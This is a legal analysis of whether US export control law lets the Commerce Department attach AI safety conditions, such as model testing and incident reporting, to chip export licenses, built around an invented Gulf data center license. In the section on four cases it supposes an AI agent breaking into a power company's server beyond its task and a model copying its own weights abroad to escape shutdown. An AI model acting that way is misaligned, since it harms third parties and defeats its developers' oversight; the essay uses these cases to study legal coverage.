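# Can US export control law require AI safety conditions on chip licenses?

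## How chip licensing works and what a safety condition would add

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, and to which countries and buyers. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. These include the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For some destinations and buyers, these rules forbid shipping an advanced AI chip without a license from BIS. A license can carry conditions, and the export is lawful only as long as the parties obey them.

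BIS already uses license conditions to keep chips away from buyers it distrusts. Whether it could also use them to make a buyer run its AI work more safely is a separate legal question that no court has answered. Such a condition might require the foreign company receiving the chips to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents, or ask permission before a very large training run. No AI chip license is publicly known to contain such a term, but this is weak evidence about what licenses contain, since BIS does not publish them. Without a known example, any answer has to rest on the text of the statute, what BIS has done in comparable cases, and how courts read the powers of agencies.

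### Who applies and who decides

ECRA, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Authority of the President*, requires the President to control the export of covered items from the United States, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country, which the EAR define as a change of user or use. Reexports and transfers matter for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of them and many never pass through the United States. BIS controls those chips through its foreign direct product rule, which makes a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR if its maker relied on certain American technology or software. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman.

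The Secretary of Commerce holds the day-to-day powers and exercises them through BIS. These powers include keeping the list of controlled items, requiring licenses, attaching conditions to them, suspending or revoking them, and obtaining whatever information the work requires.

The seller normally applies for the license. For chips leaving the United States, that is the exporter, typically a chip designer or server manufacturer; for chips moving between two foreign countries, it is the company that ships them. The application is filed online and lists the items, their quantity and value, the "ultimate consignee" who will receive them, the end users and the intended use. BIS is not allowed to charge a fee. The data center that will hold the chips is named on the form but usually does not file it, so a condition on how the data center trains its models would apply to a company that did not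 request the license.

BIS then circulates the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gives those departments 30 days to make a recommendation. Congress endorsed the order in ECRA as the model for the process, and added that BIS should try to finish most applications within 30 days. Disagreements go up through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President, but the whole process can take no more than 90 days. Policy sometimes comes from outside these formal channels. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written its November 2026 chip rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

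BIS announces in advance how it will review license applications for each kind of export. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless the agencies find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal unless they find a reason to approve. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Conditions matter more when BIS expects to approve an application, since the terms are then most of what is left to negotiate, than when it expects to refuse, since few of those applications result in a license.

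### What follows when someone breaks a condition

ECRA's penalties section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, makes it unlawful to act contrary to a license or to fail to do what a license requires. Breaking a license condition is therefore a violation even if the original shipment was lawful.

The section, as enacted in 2018, lets BIS impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce adjusts the dollar figure every year for inflation. For large chip orders, the transaction value sets the maximum, so a violation involving a $1 billion sale could bring a penalty of up to $2 billion. BIS does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. Criminal penalties require a willful violation and can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

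Fines and prison terms are hard to enforce against a company with no offices or executives in the United States, so the other sanctions probably matter more to a foreign data center. BIS can suspend or revoke the license, which stops any undelivered chips. It can also issue a denial order, which bars the company from future transactions in goods subject to US export controls. The data center would then lose its supply of spare parts and next-generation chips.

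Chips that have already been delivered are harder to control, because revoking a license does not bring them back. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from using, storing, servicing, selling or financing a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Read literally, this could make it unlawful to keep running the chips. BIS seems to take this possibility seriously. It issued guidance on chip licensing on May 31, 2026, and an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq (2026) quotes a passage in which BIS reassured legitimate data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips they already had. BIS would have had no reason to say this if it thought it had no authority over installed chips.

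### Which exports need a license

In ECRA, Congress tied the power to impose conditions to "licenses or other authorizations", so BIS can attach a safety condition only where the law requires a license or some other permission. This is the first major limit on using chip licenses to require AI safety measures. BIS could not attach a condition when an American company buys chips for a data center in Texas, because nothing is exported. Nor could it do so when a German company buys them for a data center in Frankfurt with ordinary European customers, because that export needs no license.

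In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", effective November 19, 2026. The rescission also removed the Data Center Validated End User authorization, which would have allowed vetted data centers to receive chips without separate licenses.

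The remaining requirements are narrower. The oldest covers chips bound for countries in three EAR groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). Close partners in groups A:5 and A:6 are exempt. Before November, the requirement covered about 40 destinations, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists China, Russia and Iran, but also Vietnam, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman.

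In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged chips sent there too likely to reach forbidden users. Recipients in these five countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States and the exporter files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must identify the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date, all of which concern the hardware and who has it. The exemption does not cover the older destinations, so an American cloud company building in Saudi Arabia still needs a license.

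Since November 2023, a license has also been required for chips going to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the business operates. Chips for a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary, for example, need a license. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The November rule adds a related control on data centers anywhere that provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power.

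| Destination or recipient | Is a license needed? | How BIS leans |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside A:5 and A:6 (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and others) | Yes, even for American recipients | Presumption of approval |
| D:5 countries and Macau, and companies with a headquarters or parent there, anywhere | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some lower-performance chips for China and Macau |
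| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is US-headquartered and the exporter reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless every recipient is a government body or on the approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Data centers anywhere serving D:5 or Macau companies above the TPP threshold | Yes, with an exception for some product-recommendation systems | Case by case |
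| Other destinations | Generally no | |

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule created a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) counts the UAE requirement among the new ones, while the analysis in Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the favorable treatment the country obtained in July. The July regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports the second reading in substance. BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5, but announced that it would keep enforcing the license requirement for AI chips there unless the ultimate consignee and all end users were UAE government agencies or companies on an approved list. A UAE company not on the list therefore already needed a license in August, before the November rule, and still needs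 one.

Holland & Knight still has a point about form. In July, the UAE requirement depended on a worldwide rule that BIS was otherwise enforcing only in part. When BIS narrowed that rule in November, it would no longer have covered a country in group A:5, so BIS had to name the UAE explicitly to keep it covered.

The approved list consists of two UAE companies and eight large American technology companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). If the two UAE companies have not become American companies by April 6, 2027, they must apply again to stay on it.

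The November rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The change appears to be only in wording. Holland & Knight quotes a definition in which "SI tools" include software that ranks products for online shoppers, and such software is not superintelligent in the usual sense of far exceeding human ability.

### Security conditions and AI safety conditions

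The publicly known conditions on AI chips are mostly security conditions, meant to prevent theft, diversion or use by a barred party. The clearest recent examples are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), which opened the way for some sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 by moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The recipient must have security procedures and screen its customers so that no barred party can use the chips remotely. A third party must also test the chips' performance. Another condition protects American buyers' supply by limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that the seller ships to customers in the United States.

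An AI safety condition is meant to reduce the danger from models that the chip recipient itself builds or runs. Even if no chips are diverted, every customer passes screening, and the facility is secure, a company in good standing can train a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon.

The two kinds of condition can look alike on paper. Both may call for testing, but the January rule has a third party test the chip to confirm that it is no more powerful than the seller claims, whereas a safety condition would have someone test the model. Both may also call for reports, but the first kind would cover events such as 400 chips going missing, and a safety condition would cover events such as a model breaking into an outside computer system. Some duties would serve both purposes. For example, a log of large training runs could help BIS spot a Chinese customer behind a shell company,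 and it would also show who was building the most capable models.

The November rule has a security purpose. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), BIS said the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. One provision, though, depends on what kind of AI system the chips would run. The exception for recommendation systems excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The purpose is still security, because the provision governs what a Chinese company may do with rented computing power, but it shows that a rule about chips can depend on the software they run.

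### An invented license

Legal argument about conditions in general tends to go vague, so the analysis here uses one example throughout. The license is invented, and so are its parties. BIS authorizes an American company to ship 50,000 H200-class chips to a data center in a Gulf state other than the UAE. Local investors own the data center. It trains its own models, rents out spare capacity, and has no customers from China or any other D:5 country. Alongside the usual security conditions, the license contains three clauses:

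- Clause A: before the recipient deploys a large model, it must test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Clause B: the recipient must report any serious incident involving its models within 72 hours.
- Clause C: the recipient may not carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations without consent.

This setting is the most favorable one for the clauses. The other Gulf states are in group D:4, so the shipment needs a license regardless of the recipient, and BIS starts from a presumption of approval. Because the recipient is foreign and did not apply for the license, the setting also raises the question of how far a condition can reach beyond the applicant.

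The figure in clause C has a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which used 10^26 operations as the threshold for its controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). An H200 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieved 40 percent of that rate, a common planning assumption, the data center's 50,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in just under two months.

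## Do national security and foreign policy include AI safety?

Congress wrote ECRA mainly with weapons and rival militaries in mind, so the Act covers AI safety unevenly. Its list of threats includes people who do harm on purpose, which gives BIS good grounds to worry about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The list fits accidents badly, but some of the dangers that AI safety researchers fear most are accidents, in which a system does damage nobody intended. To address those accidents, BIS would have to rely on foreign policy, a purpose that Congress left almost undefined. The argument for doing so is reasonable but open to challenge.

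The power to control exports depends on the purposes Congress set out in 50 U.S.C. § 4811, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. In § 4812(a), Congress directed the President to control exports "in order to carry out" the policy in § 4811. At the end of § 4811, it allowed the government to use the Act's authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in that section's ten paragraphs. The licensing section, § 4815, repeats the link to these purposes. A license term that serves none of them therefore falls outside the Act.

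A more workable reading of "all of the objectives" is that BIS must consider every objective and may not pursue one by ignoring the rest. Taken literally, the phrase would make licensing impossible, because the objectives include helping American and NATO forces work together and protecting human rights, and few exports advance both.

Section 4812(a) also gives the President broader power over items than over activities. The President controls exports of items by anyone, American or foreign. The power over activities themselves covers only "United States persons" and only six fields, including missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. AI development is not one of the six, and the Gulf data center in the invented license is not a United States person, so BIS can regulate the data center's safety practices only through its control of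 the chips.

### The purposes clause by clause

Paragraph (1) of § 4811 permits export controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy and "only to the extent necessary" for two aims. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US national security. The second is to restrict items when necessary to "further significantly" US foreign policy or to fulfill declared international obligations.

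The military aim provides little basis for AI safety conditions. A Gulf company that releases a chatbot without testing it is careless, but the lack of testing doesn't add to any country's military potential.

The phrase "only to the extent necessary" limits how much BIS can require in a condition. If BIS is worried about biological weapons, it can easily defend a test of what a model knows about pathogens, but it would struggle to defend a test of whether the model gives fair hiring advice. BIS could answer that a conditional approval restricts trade less than a refusal, which it could also have chosen, but that answer works only if the refusal would itself have served a permitted purpose.

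Paragraph (2) lists the purposes in more detail:

| Clause of § 4811(2) | Purpose | Bearing on the safety of a recipient's own models |
|---|---|---|
| (A)(i) | Keep items out of the spread of weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons | Strong where a model could help someone make such a weapon |
| (A)(ii) | Prevent destabilizing build-ups of conventional weapons | Slight |
| (A)(iii) | Keep items out of acts of terrorism | Strong for deliberate use by terrorists |
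| (A)(iv) | Keep items out of military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies | Turns on who has the model, whether or not it is safe |
| (A)(v) | Keep items out of deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure | Strong for attacks, weak for accidents |
| (B), (C), (F) | Preserve US military superiority, strengthen the defense industry, work with NATO forces | Slight |
| (D) | Carry out US foreign policy, including human rights and democracy | Open-ended |
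| (E) | Carry out commitments under international agreements and arrangements | Depends on whether an agreement has safety terms |
| (G) | Focus national security controls on core technologies and other items that could pose a serious threat | Covers AI chips, but as a limit on which items to control |

This list does not include national security as a purpose of its own. Congress declared that national security and foreign policy require controls "for the following purposes", then listed particular threats and military goals under national security. Foreign policy, by contrast, appears as a single purpose in clause (D). The list can therefore omit a danger that people would ordinarily call a national security matter.

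Clause (G) comes closest to a general security purpose, and AI chips easily qualify as technology that someone could use to pose a serious threat. But Congress wrote the clause to make BIS concentrate its controls on the most important items. An instruction to be selective about hardware is hard to read as authority over how a buyer develops software.

The remaining paragraphs mostly concern how to run the system. Paragraph (3) requires BIS to keep evaluating how its controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness, so a chip seller could object that safety conditions drive customers to foreign suppliers. Under paragraph (6), unilateral controls should be limited to protecting "specific" American interests. Paragraph (8) helps BIS more, because it calls for a system flexible enough "to address new threats in the future", and an agent that breaks into computers unprompted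 is certainly a new threat. But this phrase describes a quality the system should have, alongside transparency and predictability, and does not add to the purposes in paragraph (2).

Under § 4814, the departments advise the President on "specific threats" that the Act's authority may address. The repeated word "specific" suggests that BIS would do better to cite a particular danger than AI risk in general when justifying a condition.

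*AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a student article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. It also finds that the statute's economic provisions restrain BIS, and concludes that AI controls should be narrow. ECRA's breadth came from concern about emerging technologies in the rivalry with China, so it is stronger evidence that BIS may control a wide range of technologies than that Congress wanted BIS to make foreign AI companies more careful.

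### Four cases

BIS has its strongest case when the risk is that a model will help a user build a biological weapon. Weapons of mass destruction come first on the list of threats, and in § 4813 Congress also required American persons to get a license even for activities that "may support" the development of biological weapons.

Clause (A) is still an awkward fit because it is about controlling the release of items "for use in" the listed activities. The Gulf data center buys chips to train and run models, and the person who wants the weapon is a stranger who later uses one of those models. BIS therefore has to count what the model makes possible as part of the chip's use. It already reasons in a similar way when it restricts chips for China, since a chip helps an army mainly through the software that runs on it. In that case, though, BIS distrusts the customer, while here the customer is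 innocent and the wrongdoer is unknown. This makes the link between the chip and the weapon looser, but it probably holds because the clause doesn't require the recipient to share the user's purpose.

Using a model to deliberately attack a power grid falls under the infrastructure clause, which covers "activities undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure". The intent that matters is the attacker's. The infrastructure does not have to be American, but the interference must be significant, so defacing a utility's website would not count. The chip is again linked to the attack through the model, and this link has the same weakness as in the weapons case.

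**An AI agent might break into outside systems without being told to.** Suppose the data center asks an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to repair faulty software. While doing this, the agent guesses the password to a power company's server, copies a file it needs, and knocks the control room offline for a day.

The disruption is real, but no person undertook anything "specifically to cause" it. BIS could argue that the agent itself acted with a purpose, since the clause doesn't specify whose activities it covers. But the agent's goal, if it had one, was the file, and the disruption was a by-product. If by-products counted, the word "specifically" would be redundant.

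The neighboring clause on military programs strengthens this reading. It covers programs that "could pose a threat", which requires no intent. Congress could likewise have written the infrastructure clause to cover activities that could disrupt infrastructure, but it chose narrower words. Many break-ins would also fall outside the infrastructure clause because the agent entered an online shop or a university server rather than critical infrastructure.

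BIS can justify some AI safety conditions indirectly, as protection against deliberate attacks. A model that can break into a power company unprompted can probably do so on request, so testing its hacking ability helps BIS guard against such attacks. This reasoning would support part of clause A of the invented license, but not a condition whose only aim was to stop agents from exceeding their instructions.

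If a model copied its own weights to rented servers in another country and kept running where its developer could not shut it down, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights might have let BIS treat the copy itself as a controlled item. However, Holland & Knight note that BIS removed that control with the rest of the rule.

None of the listed threats fits this case. No country's armed forces have gained anything, and nobody has used the model for a weapon or a terrorist act. If a hostile military captured the copy, the clause on military programs would apply, but the problem would be much like theft, which security conditions already address. The list would not cover a model that was only operating outside human control, though such a model could be more dangerous than any of the listed threats.

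### Whether foreign policy fills the gap

The argument that BIS can deal with accidents under the heading of foreign policy has four premises:

1. Congress made foreign policy a purpose in its own right, separate from military potential and the listed threats.
2. The President decides what US foreign policy is.
3. The President has made it an aim of foreign policy that companies abroad should not build dangerous AI systems with American chips.
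4. The condition is necessary to further that aim significantly.

If all four hold, a safety condition serves a purpose in § 4811. Whether BIS has the power to pursue that purpose through a license condition is a separate question.

Foreign policy is plainly a separate purpose in the text, since it appears in both paragraph (1) and paragraph (2). The President's authority to set it is also fairly secure, because courts are reluctant to tell a President what American interests abroad are.

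Premise 3 is a factual claim, and BIS's public explanation of the latest chip controls does not establish it. The agency's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes a commitment to promoting American technology worldwide while keeping it from uses that threaten national security. It does not mention the safety of models that legitimate customers build. An executive order could make the safety of those models a policy aim, and a later order could remove that aim equally quickly.

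Whether a condition is necessary and significantly furthers the aim depends on the recipient. A data center with 50,000 advanced chips can train a very capable model, so tests there could matter a good deal. BIS would have a harder time justifying a condition if the recipient could buy comparable chips from a non-American supplier and train the same model without conditions.

The main objection is that this reading of "foreign policy" is too broad. If foreign policy means whatever the President wants to happen abroad, clause (D) already covers terrorism, weapons proliferation and international commitments, and Congress had no reason to list them separately. Courts try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute redundant. The objection is especially strong for the infrastructure clause, which Congress limited to activities undertaken "specifically" to cause disruption. BIS would be using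 foreign policy to cover accidental disruption, which that limit excludes.

Section 4813 requires Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States, and it ties that list to the threats in § 4811(2)(A) alone. Clause (A) therefore serves a separate purpose even if foreign policy is very broad, which is a good answer to the claim that the other clauses would be pointless. The same provision would make it hard for BIS to add "unsafe AI development" to the list of threatening end uses, because no part of clause (A) describes it. The hypothetical license avoids this difficulty because the shipment needs a license due to its destination, and § 4815 ties licensing to all of § 4811.

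The history of export controls also weakens the objection. *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper by the consulting firm International Business-Government Counsellors for the National Academy of Sciences, describes what the government then controlled on foreign policy grounds: ingredients for chemical weapons, goods for states that supported terrorism, and military equipment for unstable regions. Congress later put several of these subjects in clause (A), so the threats listed there overlapped somewhat with foreign policy from the start.

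A narrower reading of foreign policy avoids both extremes. Clause (D) gives two examples, the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy, and both concern how people and governments behave abroad and what part the United States wants to play in it. An aim of that kind would qualify if the President had adopted it, but a preference for better engineering at a foreign company, with no diplomatic aim behind it, would not. Foreign policy could then support an AI safety condition, but BIS would have to show that the policy exists and explain how the condition serves it. This seems the best reading of the text, though a court hostile to safety conditions could rely on the word "specifically" to reach a different result.

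### Human rights licensing as precedent

BIS has long used export licensing for nonmilitary aims, most clearly to protect human rights. It requires licenses to export police and other "crime control" equipment to most countries, partly to keep foreign governments from using it against their own people.

In October 2020, BIS widened this policy with the rule *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020), which changed the test for crime-control items. Under the earlier wording, quoted in Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*, the outcome depended on evidence that the importing country's government "may have violated internationally recognized human rights". The new wording requires only a risk that someone, including a private party, will use the items to violate or abuse human rights.

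BIS also extended human rights review to items that need a license for any other reason except short supply. It gave telecommunications, information security equipment and sensors as examples and named censorship and surveillance among the abuses of concern. Clifford Chance's *Amending the Way Export Licenses Will Be Granted (or Not)* (2020) called the change a new ground for refusing licenses across a broad range of goods.

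The extension is the most useful part for AI safety because it lets BIS require a license for one reason and judge the application for another. AI chips need licenses mainly because of their military value, but under the 2020 policy BIS can also refuse a license because the buyer might use the chips for mass surveillance. By the same logic, BIS could consider whether the buyer is likely to build a dangerous model.

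On the same day, BIS created a new license requirement in *Controls on Exports and Reexports of Water Cannon Systems* (2020). Congress had recently banned the export of water cannons to the Hong Kong police. BIS went much further and required a license for exports to most of the world outside NATO and certain other allies, citing the foreign policy of protecting human rights. American police can buy water cannons without BIS's permission, so BIS imposed the control without a matching rule at home. It could likewise defend a safety condition for foreign data centers even if American ones faced no such duty.

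Courts have so far not blocked BIS from listing companies over alleged forced labor. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court declined to suspend one such listing, of a Chinese textile company.

Human rights licensing, though, has three weaknesses as a precedent for AI safety. First, Congress named human rights in the Act but not AI safety. Second, Congress had required licenses for crime-control equipment since the 1970s, so BIS was extending a practice that Congress had started. Third, the 2020 policy addresses deliberate abuse. For goods outside the crime-control category, BIS looks at whether the end user could use them "specifically to violate or abuse human rights", and "specifically" is the same word that causes the problem in the infrastructure clause. So although the precedent is good evidence that foreign policy extends beyond military matters, it does little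 to show that foreign policy covers accidents.

One part of BIS's reasoning does apply to AI safety. The regulation says that one goal of the controls is to "distance the United States from such violations", so the government may refuse to be associated with a harm even if it cannot prevent it. A President could apply the same reasoning to a disaster caused by a model trained on American chips.

### How the 1979 Act treated the two grounds

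Before ECRA, the *Export Administration Act of 1979* put national security and foreign policy controls in separate sections, each with its own grant of power and procedures. Foreign policy controls had far more restrictions. They expired after a year unless the President extended them, and before imposing one he had to consider its chance of success, the reaction of other countries and the harm to American exporters. He also had to determine that the government had made reasonable efforts to reach the goal by negotiation or other means.

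Two episodes persuaded Congress to tighten these rules. President Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union, and in 1981 President Reagan responded to martial law in Poland by restricting exports of equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. In 1982 Reagan extended these controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign products made with American technology. European companies defied the order, foreign competitors took the sales, and the administration lifted the sanctions within months, according to International Business-Government Counsellors.

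Congress amended the Act in 1985 so that the President had to do more than consider the various factors. Under the amended version, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Foreign policy controls* (2016), he had to determine that a control was likely to achieve its purpose, that negotiation could not achieve the same purpose, and that the benefit to foreign policy was at least as great as the cost to American companies. He also had to report to Congress before the control took effect. An AI safety control based on foreign policy would have had to meet these requirements every time the President imposed or expanded it.

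Congress repealed nearly all of the 1979 Act in 2018. It carried the national security and foreign policy aims into ECRA in almost the same words, including "only to the extent necessary" and "further significantly". But it placed both under a single grant of power in § 4812(a) and dropped the yearly expiry and required findings for foreign policy controls.

This history mostly favors BIS. Congress had previously restricted the use of foreign policy as a ground for controls, and it chose not to repeat most of those restrictions. A challenger could reply that a broad reading of foreign policy was acceptable only while the President had to justify each control to Congress, and that courts should now read "necessary" and "significantly" more strictly to make up for the lost checks. That argument is reasonable as policy, but judges who accepted it would be using interpretation to restore limits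 that Congress removed.

The merger also helps BIS because a company that objected to a safety condition would find it harder to show that the condition rested on the weaker ground. Under the 1979 Act, Commerce had to tell a refused applicant which ground it had relied on. ECRA still requires a reason for a refusal, but BIS can cite both grounds together, as it did in November when it referred to threats to "national security and foreign policy interests".

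Even under the old law, the government used security controls for foreign policy purposes. Western countries then coordinated their export controls through CoCom, whose members could ask for exceptions to the shared embargo if the security risk was acceptable. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States opposed all exceptions for Soviet buyers until after the withdrawal in 1989. International Business-Government Counsellors classify this as a foreign policy reaction, although it affected only goods that CoCom controlled for security reasons. A safety condition on AI chips would be similar, because BIS would be using a control that exists for military reasons to pursue a different aim. However, Congress wrote the Soviet policy into the Act in 1985, and it has done nothing similar for AI safety.

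### International commitments

Clause (E) offers a firmer basis if the United States makes an agreement with safety terms. It covers "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements, including multilateral export control regimes". If the United States and the Gulf state in the example agreed that large data centers with American chips would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, BIS could present clause A of the license as carrying out that agreement, and would not have to define foreign policy. An agreement between two countries could qualify, because clause (E) mentions multilateral regimes only as an example.

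A non-binding arrangement would probably be enough. Congress paired "obligations" with "commitments" and "agreements" with "arrangements", and the broader word in each pair would add little if only binding treaties counted. The export control regimes in the clause also support this reading, since they rest largely on political commitments. CoCom was an informal body without a treaty, and the 1979 Act referred to multilateral agreements "formal or informal" in describing the controls that members had agreed on. Paragraph (1) of § 4811 mentions only "declared international obligations", but a President who had signed a non-binding arrangement could rely on the foreign policy half of that paragraph.

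The wording of the arrangement would matter more than its legal form. If the Gulf state promised to make its data centers safe and the United States promised only to supply chips, approving the license would fulfill the American commitment with or without clause A. Clause (E) does not specify whose commitments it means, whereas paragraph (1) refers to the obligations of the United States, so BIS could argue that clause (E) also lets it help a partner keep its promises. It would be safer for the two governments to state in the arrangement that American licenses will include the tests.

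Some judges might be uneasy that a President could expand his own powers by signing a joint statement with a friendly government. But Congress invited something like this when it included "arrangements", and controls would still have to be necessary. The arrangement would also support only the duties it describes. A joint statement about testing would help BIS defend clause A of the invented license, but not clause C, which requires the data center to get consent for its largest training runs.

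## The power to attach conditions to a license

Even if an AI safety condition serves one of ECRA's purposes, BIS still needs legal authority to impose it. Congress let BIS attach conditions to licenses but did not list the subjects they may cover. The best reading is that BIS may control how the recipient uses the licensed chips when that use bears on one of the Act's purposes. That reading would support parts of the invented license, but BIS would have to narrow other parts to cover only models trained or run on those chips.

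### What Congress wrote

The power to attach conditions to a license comes from § 4813(a)(5) of the U.S. Code. There, Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to require licenses for controlled exports, reexports and transfers, including by "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons". The conditions must be "with respect to such licenses or other authorizations".

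Because Congress named foreign persons, BIS can address a condition to the Gulf data center as well as to the American company selling the chips. The scope of the phrase "with respect to such licenses" is less clear. Courts usually read such phrases broadly. In *Lamar, Archer & Cofrin v. Appling* (2018), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court reasoned that the word "respecting" generally extends a provision to matters related to its subject. Even so, a condition has to relate to a license, which is permission to send or transfer a particular item. A duty to test a model trained on the licensed chips relates to that permission fairly closely, but a duty to test a model that the same company trained years earlier on other hardware barely does.

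Paragraph (7) of § 4813(a) lets BIS "require measures for compliance with the export controls established under this subchapter". BIS could use it to check that a recipient is obeying a condition, for example by requiring an outside audit. But it applies only where a valid control already exists, so it can't create a duty to test models. A separate paragraph covers the information BIS may demand.

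Paragraph (16) is a catch-all that lets BIS take any other action "necessary to carry out this subchapter" if the action is "not otherwise prohibited by law". Courts usually read a catch-all in light of the items listed before it, which here are mostly the ordinary tools of export control, such as lists of controlled items, licenses, inspections and the monitoring of shipments. BIS could rely on paragraph (16) to fill a gap in a licensing program, perhaps by setting up a way to approve outside testers, but it would be a weak basis for a new field of regulation.

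Conditions must also serve the policy in § 4811, because § 4815(a) ties the whole licensing procedure to it.

### What BIS's regulations add

Under the licensing part of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a license authorizes the items, end uses and parties described in the application "unless limited by a condition". Despite the word "limited", a condition can also require the recipient to do something. The same regulations give the example of a report that the ultimate consignee must make, and the Bureau's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* treats failing to take an action that a license requires as a violation. A condition can therefore impose a duty to test or report, though there may be limits on what that duty can cover.

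General Prohibition Nine, in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *General Prohibitions*, repeats ECRA's ban on violating a license condition, and no license exception excuses a violation. The prohibition doesn't help decide which conditions are valid, because BIS cannot use a regulation to expand the power Congress gave it.

To make a safety clause binding, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to label it a condition rather than a "rider." BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) describe a condition as a requirement on the parties named in the license, and a rider as explanatory language that BIS adds to clarify or remind. If BIS put clause A of the invented license in a rider, the data center could ignore it without violating the license.

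BIS could also pursue safety through the description of the end use in the license application. In December 2014 it stopped routinely adding conditions such as "civil end use only", because a license already allows only the uses described in the application. If an applicant described a data center that tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the data center then skipped the tests, BIS could argue that it was using the chips outside the license. But a court might find that the authorized use was training and running AI models, and that the testing was only a detail of how the company planned to do that. An express condition requiring the tests would reduce that risk.

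### Three readings of the power

On a **narrow reading**, BIS may use conditions only to keep an item away from barred users and barred uses. The best argument for this reading is that the neighboring paragraphs of § 4813(a) require BIS to list dangerous persons and end uses, prohibit unauthorized exports, and restrict transfers to anyone on the list. A condition "with respect to" a license would then serve to keep the chips where BIS allowed them to go. Many of the conditions that BIS once routinely used fit this reading, such as the bans on resale, military use, and access by nationals of embargoed countries mentioned in the 2014 FAQs.

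The main objection is that Congress put no such limit in paragraph (5)(A), although it expressly referred to listed persons and end uses in paragraph (4). Licensing under ECRA also has wider aims. In § 4815(d), Congress ordered BIS to refuse any export that would significantly harm the American defense industry, even if the buyer is trustworthy. BIS's human rights policy and its January 2026 limit on the volume of chips for China are also not limited to barred users. These two examples are weaker evidence than the statute because they show only how BIS understands its power, and BIS could be wrong.

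On a **middle reading**, BIS may regulate any use of the licensed item that bears on a purpose in § 4811. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* supports this reading because it counts a change of end use as a transfer. Suppose a data center gets chips for weather forecasting and later uses them to train a large language model. Even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, the change may count as a transfer that BIS can control. In § 4814, Congress also gave several departments a role in approving policies for "end-use monitoring", so it plainly expected BIS to care about what happens to an item after delivery.

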